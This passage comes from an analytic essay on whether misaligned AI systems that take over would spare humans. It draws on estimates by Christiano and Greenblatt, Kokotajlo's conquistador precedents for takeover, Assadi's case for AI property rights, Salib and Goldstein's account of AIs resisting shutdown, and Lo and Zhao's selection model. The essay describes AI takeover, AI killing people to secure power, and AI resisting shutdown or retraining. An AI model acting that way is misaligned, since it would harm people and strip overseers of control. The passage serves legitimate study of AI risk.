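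The argument that violence isn't worthwhile for the attacker is sound but limited. Native nations could have made it in 1790, when they were defeating American armies, but it stopped protecting them once the balance of power changed. It also applies better to people's bodies than to their land, which is more valuable. Whether property law could keep land hard to take is a separate dispute.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

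If sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's resources, an AI that cared about humans even slightly might do it. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued this in a long comment on Soares's essay. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Sparing them would mainly cause delay, because building industry as fast as possible would wreck the places where people live. He thought that avoiding this would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year.

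A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on things that matter little to them, including respect for gods they don't believe in. He thought an AI might well have some slight regard for the civilisation that created it, and he knew of no convincing reason to be sure it would have none.

Human treatment of other species is a mixed precedent. People spend much more than a trillionth of their income on conservation, but they have also driven many species extinct, usually without meaning to.

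Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, mainly for reasons other than indifference. AI systems at war with each other might need to grow quickly or seize resources. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to be sure of winning. An AI might also have some plan for Earth in particular, or be unwilling to wait.

Rivalry matters so much because an AI loses little by delaying only if it has no competitors. Suppose two groups of AI systems each own half of all industry, and each doubles what it has every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its share falls from a half to a third. If both paused, neither would lose share, but each would have to trust the other to pause. The American government had similar trouble with squatters, who crossed treaty lines regardless of what officials had promised.

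Soares raised another danger that has little to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, and the first might kill them to prevent it. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, replied that an AI could assign several AI guards to every human, and that this would take modest resources compared with keeping the humans alive. This seems right for an AI firmly in control, but less so for one still fighting for power.

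Ryan Greenblatt, who agreed with much of Christiano's argument, gave his own estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). These estimates are for a scenario in which AI systems with aims their developers did not intend have already taken over.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Growth of AI industry | 15% |
| A desire to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition | 4% |
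| Killing to gain or keep power | 5% |

Greenblatt put the total chance of extinction at about 25% and expected around half of all living people to die. He thought it about 85% likely that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, which could come from their own concern for humans or from a deal with others who cared, such as aliens. He called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the numbers are best read as his opinions. Still, they show that the argument from the size of space is limited, since only the first row depends much on how badly an AI needs Earth's resources.

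An AI might also keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt noted that an AI that cared slightly about humans could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, because either would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. People in the shelter would survive as a species but lose all their land.

Another difficulty is that "caring slightly" can mean two different things. By common estimates, about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and the expansion of the universe carries about four of them out of reach each year. A month's delay therefore puts about a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars, out of reach. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to human welfare could set aside 20 galaxies, so it would accept the delay. An AI that gave human survival a fixed value, equal to that of a thousand stars,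 would refuse. This second AI would have spared people if it could never leave the solar system, so a larger universe makes humans less safe from it. Christiano and Greenblatt have the first kind of concern in mind, but nobody knows which kind training would produce, if either.

Soares has a different objection. An AI that cared about people might not care about them as they are. People who love dogs have bred them into shapes that no wolf would have chosen. Similarly, an AI that liked something about humans might replace them with a version it liked better, and Soares does not count that as survival. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving all of alignment.

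Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the objection in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers "Not in the way that matters" and argues that niceness is not a single quantity, so an AI that behaves well 95% of the time might not give humans even a modest share of its resources. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* concludes that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

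The objection is a good reason not to count on slight concern, but it does not justify that much confidence, because it shows that concern could go wrong in many ways without showing how often it would. If the AI is completely indifferent to people, Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument, since even a small gain is worth taking if it exceeds the resources used to get it. If the AI is hostile, abundant resources elsewhere would not protect people, because it would kill them even if doing so used more resources than it gained. The size of space helps people mainly if an AI has some concern for them but would not sacrifice much for their sake.

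### How long the room would last

The Sun's output is about 2.2 billion times what Earth receives. An AI economy that already used all of Earth's sunlight would have to double its energy use about 31 times to use the Sun's entire output, since 2^31 is about 2.1 billion.

| Growth in energy use | From today's use to all of Earth's sunlight | From there to all of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 31 years |
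| 15% a year | 65 years | 154 years |
| 3% a year | 307 years | 728 years |
| 1% a year | 911 years | 2,162 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 133 years for the second step at 15% annual growth comes from rounding. Their unrounded numbers give 143 years if growth is continuous, and 154 if it compounds once a year. They also start from humanity's total energy use, although AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's use would add roughly 40 years to the first step at that growth rate.

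Waste heat would become a problem well before sunlight ran out. Energy from fusion or fossil fuels ends up as heat that Earth has to radiate into space. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, 67 years of 15% annual growth in energy use would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. By the same physics, Earth would warm by 3°C after 40 years of such growth, when energy from these sources reached about 260 times today's total use. This would happen sooner if the warming also added water vapour to the air, as it normally does. Christiano thought industry ruining the climate was a much more plausible danger than a darkened Sun.

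Moving industry into space would therefore help people most in the early decades, by keeping the heat away from Earth. But it would have to happen before the damage was done, and the builders would have to prefer orbit to a hotter Earth, though machines can tolerate much more warming than crops can.

Beyond the Sun, the speed of light limits growth. To double its number of stars, a civilisation must push its frontier 26% further out. Even at the speed of light, that takes 26 years after the first century of expansion and 260 years after the first millennium. Exponential growth needs every doubling to take the same time, so the frontier eventually cannot expand fast enough to sustain it.

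On Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the neighbouring stars would add only about 33 years of 15% growth before expansion hit this limit. Spacecraft would probably travel slower than light. At a tenth of light speed, the frontier could not keep up with 15% growth beyond 2 light years, less than halfway to the nearest star.

More efficient machines could get more value from each unit of energy, but this does not remove the problem. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if the world economy kept doubling about every 15 years for ten thousand years, it would become 10^200 times as large. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^130 of today's world economies.

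Growth will therefore have to slow at some point, perhaps long before AI systems use most of the Sun's energy. If it slows early, Earth could stay uncrowded for a very long time, much as falling birth rates helped the gains from emigration last in parts of Europe. If growth continues at 15% until the Sun's output is fully used, the relief lasts about a century and a half. After that, every remaining source of energy, including the light that falls on Earth, becomes more valuable again.

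Earth's share of sunlight would still be worth very little to an AI that had the rest. If the AI's energy use grew by 15% a year and it was already using all the other sunlight, Earth's share would meet another tenth of a second of growth. An AI with the slightest regard for people could easily give that up, but an indifferent one would have no reason to unless taking the light set it back by more than that growth was worth.

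## Colonial precedents in the dispute over AI and human property, 2009 to 2026

An AI that cares nothing for people might still leave their land alone if taking it would endanger its own property. Several writers hope for this outcome, which depends more on what AI systems own and what they have to fear from each other than on whether they are kind. The dispute over this hope draws heavily on colonial history, in which weaker people often held land that stronger newcomers wanted.

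### The law that AIs use among themselves

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) compared choosing what kind of robots to build with choosing a country to live in. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place with work, cheap goods and little theft, and would not much care how its people answered surveys about their values. Once robots are far more capable than people, humans will be more like retirees, who have savings but no skills to sell. Hanson thought humans would be safe if the same law kept the peace among robots and between robots and humans. The economy would be so rich that even a small share of its wealth would pay for a comfortable life.

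Many of Hanson's readers expected the robots to exterminate people instead. He answered them the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), using an example from an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they would then worry that blond people might be next. Each such attack makes the next easier to organise, so everyone who takes part has more reason to fear becoming a victim. He thought this was one reason people don't band together to rob and kill retirees, although retirees are weak and often own a good deal.

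*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. The promise protects the weak only while members with most of the group's power keep it, and humans might hold very little of that power.

Hanson also thought it might be unwise to banish uploads (software copies of human minds) to space or the sea, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. He noted that people who are well integrated into a society hear early about plans to attack them, can retaliate, and have friends and business partners who would suffer too. Expansion into space could reduce competition for land on Earth and still make humans less safe, because AI systems that lived elsewhere would deal with humans less and have less need of human courts.

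### Small forces and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used colonial history to argue that an AI might not need overwhelming power to take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannon.

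Kokotajlo thought that better weapons were only part of the explanation. The invaders were also better at diplomacy and strategy, perhaps because they had done this kind of thing before. They succeeded despite knowing little about the places they attacked and fighting each other. The governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors.

Kokotajlo said he was not a historian, and some of his history needs correcting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the Spanish took credit for what was largely a war between Native states. The closest AI parallel would be a human faction that wins with the help of AI advisers and then finds that the advisers are in charge, a possibility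 Kokotajlo also raises.

He also denied picking only the successes, but there were many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept their independence for three more centuries. Albuquerque did not complete his plan, since he failed to take Aden in 1513 and the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea to other traders.

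Disease is the largest gap in the colonial analogy. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege and killed the new emperor, and the Inca were in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war. After readers objected, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. He said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall view had not changed. The caveat was probably right, at least for Mexico and Peru. Albuquerque won without the help of an epidemic, but he captured ports rather than whole empires.

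The Spanish conquests still support the modest claim that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes win by exploiting its enemies' divisions. The infighting among the Spaniards also shows that conquerors do not have to be united to dispossess someone else.

### Why an AI might fear being next

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, has developed Hanson's argument furthest. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last revised in January 2026, proposes that future AI systems with lasting goals of their own should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts.

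Assadi begins with Alaska, where everything the federal government does not own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, which leaves less to buy even for those who keep what they have. His main example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and took grain from the peasants. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Economic historians agree that the collapse was catastrophic, but Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures were not the only cause.

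The next step is to give AI systems something to lose. An AI that owns nothing has little reason to defend the law, while one with savings and trading partners would suffer if property became insecure. If a coalition of AIs took everything that humans owned, each member would learn that a strong enough coalition can do this to anyone, and would have to consider whether a future one might do it to them. In Assadi's account, this fear would protect humans even if AIs did not like them and had no use for their work. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might do better by earning money to buy them than by joining a risky revolution.

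A simple calculation shows that the argument holds even if the AIs have only a slight fear of losing their own property. Suppose that the AIs seize all human property and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI discounts future income at 5% a year and, after the seizure, faces a permanent extra risk of losing everything.

| Share of all property that humans own | Gain to AIs from taking it | Extra yearly risk that cancels the gain |
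|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |

When humans own less, less fear is enough to protect them. The table also leaves out losses from fighting and lost investment, both of which would strengthen Assadi's case. But it is based on the assumption that a seizure would create some extra risk for the AIs, which his critics doubt.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails in some circumstances. If one AI outgrew the rest of the economy within days, it would not need anyone else to keep working or investing. Assadi puts the chance of this kind of explosion in AI software at 5 to 10%. Such an explosion would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software, and he thinks this is unlikely when there is no time to build more chips or gather new data from the world. He expects AI systems to gain power gradually,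 working alongside people for a long time because their strengths and weaknesses differ from human ones.

The argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly, since they would then have no need for property law. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than people do, but he points out that even rational bargainers hide information and have trouble committing to future actions. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce an agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in the enforcer.

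Finally, AIs might agree on a rule that only AIs can own things. Assadi thinks that if there are many kinds of AI, working in many mixed organisations, a coalition of all AIs against all humans is only one of many that could form. Humans would make that coalition more likely by denying rights to every AI. He compares this with slavery, which led to revolts where slaves killed free people indiscriminately.

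### What the colonial record supports

Colonial history is a problem for Assadi's argument because settlers took so much land without seeming to fear for their own. He replies that total expropriation was rare, and that the worst cases either were irrational or involved people outside the conquerors' legal system.

He is right that most conquerors did not take everything. Hyderabad's ruling family kept its throne throughout British rule and lost it to independent India in 1948. India also offers a better example of the fear of being next than any Assadi gives. Between 1848 and 1856, the British governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several Indian states, some of them because the ruler had died without a natural heir. Other rulers could see that they might be next, and anger over the annexations contributed to the rebellion of 1857. In 1858 the British promised to respect the princes'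 rights and stopped annexing their states, which still covered about two-fifths of India in 1947.

The Spanish made nobles of some of the Aztec emperor's descendants, as Assadi says, and Spain's allies in Tlaxcala kept much of their land and self-government. But the security of a few noble families is weak evidence of how everyone else fared. Most of the population of central Mexico died within a century, mainly of disease, and the survivors owed the Spanish tribute and labour.

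Assadi also tells a story about the Mongols, who considered killing the people of northern China and turning the country into pasture. An adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. (Assadi credits *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but the story comes from Chinese sources.) This is a poor precedent for the future Assadi describes, in which humans live off their investments and may do no work at all. Yelü Chucai argued that the Chinese produced something worth taxing, and the British in India and the Spanish in Mexico also lived off the work of the people they ruled.

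In his account of Indian removal, Jefferson's policy of encouraging Native peoples to farm was working for the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it, out of racism and because the government could not control squatters. This contrast between the two presidents is too sharp, since farming had made the Cherokee less willing to sell land, not more. Jefferson also wrote in 1803 that if any tribe went to war, the United States should seize its whole country and drive it across the Mississippi.

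Assadi's claim that removal was costly has more support. The Seminole of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842. The war cost the United States an estimated $30 million to $40 million, several times what it had agreed to pay for the Cherokee's land. Assadi also says western tribes learned from removal not to trust American promises. Battles began to outnumber treaties in the 1840s, but that shift had other possible causes.

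His argument depends more on whether removal made other Americans feel less secure in what they owned, and there is little sign that it did. Federal land sales reached a record in 1836, the year after the Cherokee treaty. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes how investors in New York financed speculation in land taken from Native nations in the South. White Americans and their creditors distinguished Cherokee property from property owned by whites, and the investors evidently did not expect to lose theirs.

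The Cherokee were not wholly outside the American legal system, but their victory in the Supreme Court did not prevent their removal. Alaska, too, is less reassuring than Assadi suggests. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court decided that the government could sell timber from land claimed by a Tlingit group without compensating them, because Congress had never recognised their title. Other owners in Alaska had no reason to panic, since they held a different kind of title.

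Assadi treats Tasmania as the clearest case of colonists gaining by taking everything. He says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and that they resembled people of half a million years ago. Both claims are wrong or badly exaggerated. Our species did not exist half a million years ago. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians lost skills, including fishing, during their long isolation, but others dispute how much they lost. They did have leaders, and in 1831 Robinson, the governor's go-between, reached an agreement with two of them, Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they had negotiated a peace and that the colonists broke it.

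This correction makes Tasmania a more worrying precedent. The Tasmanians lost the island even though they could negotiate, so humans can take less comfort in being able to talk to AI systems.

### Owners who produce nothing

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview, AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan put several objections to Assadi. He argued that AIs could draw an obvious line between owners who do useful work and owners who do none. Property encourages investment because productive owners expect to keep what they earn. If humans produced nothing, AIs could take their property without discouraging any investment that mattered, and working AIs would have no reason to expect to lose their own.

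Assadi answered that working AIs will one day become obsolete too. Newer models will eventually replace the least capable AIs, which will then be living off their savings just as humans are. If those AIs have helped to establish that owners who are no longer useful can be robbed, they will have made it acceptable to rob them too.

This is a good answer if AIs expect to be replaced and care about what happens to them afterwards. Filan suggested that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they could stay useful. Assadi replied that people might be upgraded too. He also argued that even an AI with no fear of obsolescence could have reason to leave humans alone. In one example they discussed, the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand more pay. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could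 seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers before they were seized, since a computer is easier to ruin than a field.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War fits Filan's objection well. The Japanese government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell it about a third of the country's farmland at fixed prices that inflation soon made nearly worthless. It then sold most of the land to the tenants who farmed it. Japan went on to have two decades of extraordinarily fast growth. Investors could see that the government was taking land from absentee landlords and larger owners, not factories from manufacturers. The reform was limited and the landlords kept their other rights, but it shows that people can take property from one kind of owner without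 destroying confidence that other owners' property is safe.

Filan also worried that one breach would make the next easier. He supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying to take some human property, even if doing so was not quite rational. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39%, and with 1,000 it is 99%. Assadi relies on there being many kinds of AI because this makes a united front against humans less likely, but it also increases the chance that one of them will try to take property. He agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but answered that other AIs might police the offenders to protect the whole system, as the United States should have done with settlers on Cherokee land. The government's poor record with squatters makes that comparison less reassuring.

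Filan's other comparison was with animals. Pigs presumably don't want to die, but people eat them without worrying that AI will treat humans the same way. Assadi thinks that people can't trade with most animals because animals don't understand offers, and that animals don't respect rights themselves. Humans do understand property, and he expects AIs to treat humans as Amazon treats a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man could never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon does not rob him. However, Amazon may leave him alone as much because of the police as because it cares about property in general.

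Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if the world follows his advice, and at about twice that if it does not. He does not promise that humans would keep all their property. He called Jefferson's plan economically rational, though not necessarily just, and said it would have left Native peoples with perhaps 10% of their land. An AI that followed that example could take about 90% of what humans own without the total expropriation he considers irrational.

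### Protection through trade

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to have property rights, along with the rights to make contracts and sue for harm, but for a different reason. They think existing law traps humans and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. An AI company has a strong reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, so the AI has reason to resist. A law against resisting would hardly deter an AI that already expects to be shut down.

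A promise not to shut down an AI would not be enough either, because humans could break it later. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small bargains that ordinary courts could enforce, such as exchanging computing time for a medical treatment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 from peace, 1 if both attack, 5 if it attacks alone and 0 if only the other side attacks. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now add gains from trade worth 0.2 a year to each side for as long as peace lasts. At a 5% discount rate, these gains are worth 4 in total, so peace is worth 7 and attacking a peaceful partner is worth only 5. But a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking too (1 instead of 0). Trade can therefore make peace stable, but only if both sides expect peace.

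If the gains from trade fell below 0.1 a year, attacking would become the better choice again. The argument therefore depends on humans having something to offer in trade. Salib and Goldstein think humans will have something to offer for longer than most people expect, partly because of comparative advantage. Assadi's argument is stronger in this respect because it doesn't depend on what humans can offer.

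Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991), a history of the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815, fits the argument from trade but also shows its limit. Native peoples and the French traded, intermarried and settled killings by negotiation, largely because neither side could get what it wanted by force. The arrangement broke down as American power grew, and after the War of 1812 the Americans no longer needed Native peoples as allies or trading partners.

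### Protection that weakens as AI multiplies

Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion from a model of natural selection. The model has no property rights, and its AIs do not plan ahead. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy of an AI either spends some of its resources on doing something useful for humans or spends them all on copying itself. Each cycle also has a small chance of a shock, such as a hardware failure, that hits all copies at once. Humans then help to restore copies. If they can tell which ones have been useful, they restore those, so being useful is a kind of insurance against shocks.

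If humans always identify the useful copies correctly and give no other rewards, the share of copies that selection favours being useful is

useful share = p/c − (1 − p) × a

where p is the chance of a shock, c is the fraction of its resources that a useful copy gives up, and a is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, relative to the human help available per copy. (The share cannot go below zero or above one.) With p at 2% and c at 10%, a fifth of copies are useful when AIs cannot restore themselves at all. None are once AIs can do about a fifth as much for themselves as humans can do for them.

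AIs can reach that point without becoming more capable. Lo and Zhao assume that humans have a fixed total capacity for restoring AIs, so doubling the number of copies halves the help available to each. Suppose a starts at 5%.

| Number of AI copies | Self-restoration relative to human help | Useful share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 5% | 15% |
| Twice as many | 10% | 10% |
| Four times as many | 20% | 0.4% |
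| Eight times as many | 40% | 0% |

If AIs can keep growing without human help, the useful share eventually falls to zero and stays there. Lo and Zhao show that humans then die out if AIs can also outgrow them and a wholly self-serving AI population would do enough harm to outweigh natural human growth. If AIs cannot restore themselves at all, humans survive in the model, because a human collapse would make the AIs collapse too.

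Lo and Zhao assume the harm to humans in their model, and they say its thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Dilution also depends on the kind of help. Spare chips and engineers' time run short as copies multiply, but one software patch can repair every copy. In a version of the model where help works like a patch and grows with the human population, humans did well in 52% of 1,000 simulations. The simulations began from the same conditions and differed only in when shocks occurred.

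The model does not test Assadi's argument, because its AIs cannot fear what other AIs might do to them. It gives more reason to doubt that AIs will protect humans because they need human help. AI systems that built their own power stations and chip factories in space could repair themselves more easily, and in the example above, selection would stop favouring AIs that help humans while humans still did most of the repairs.
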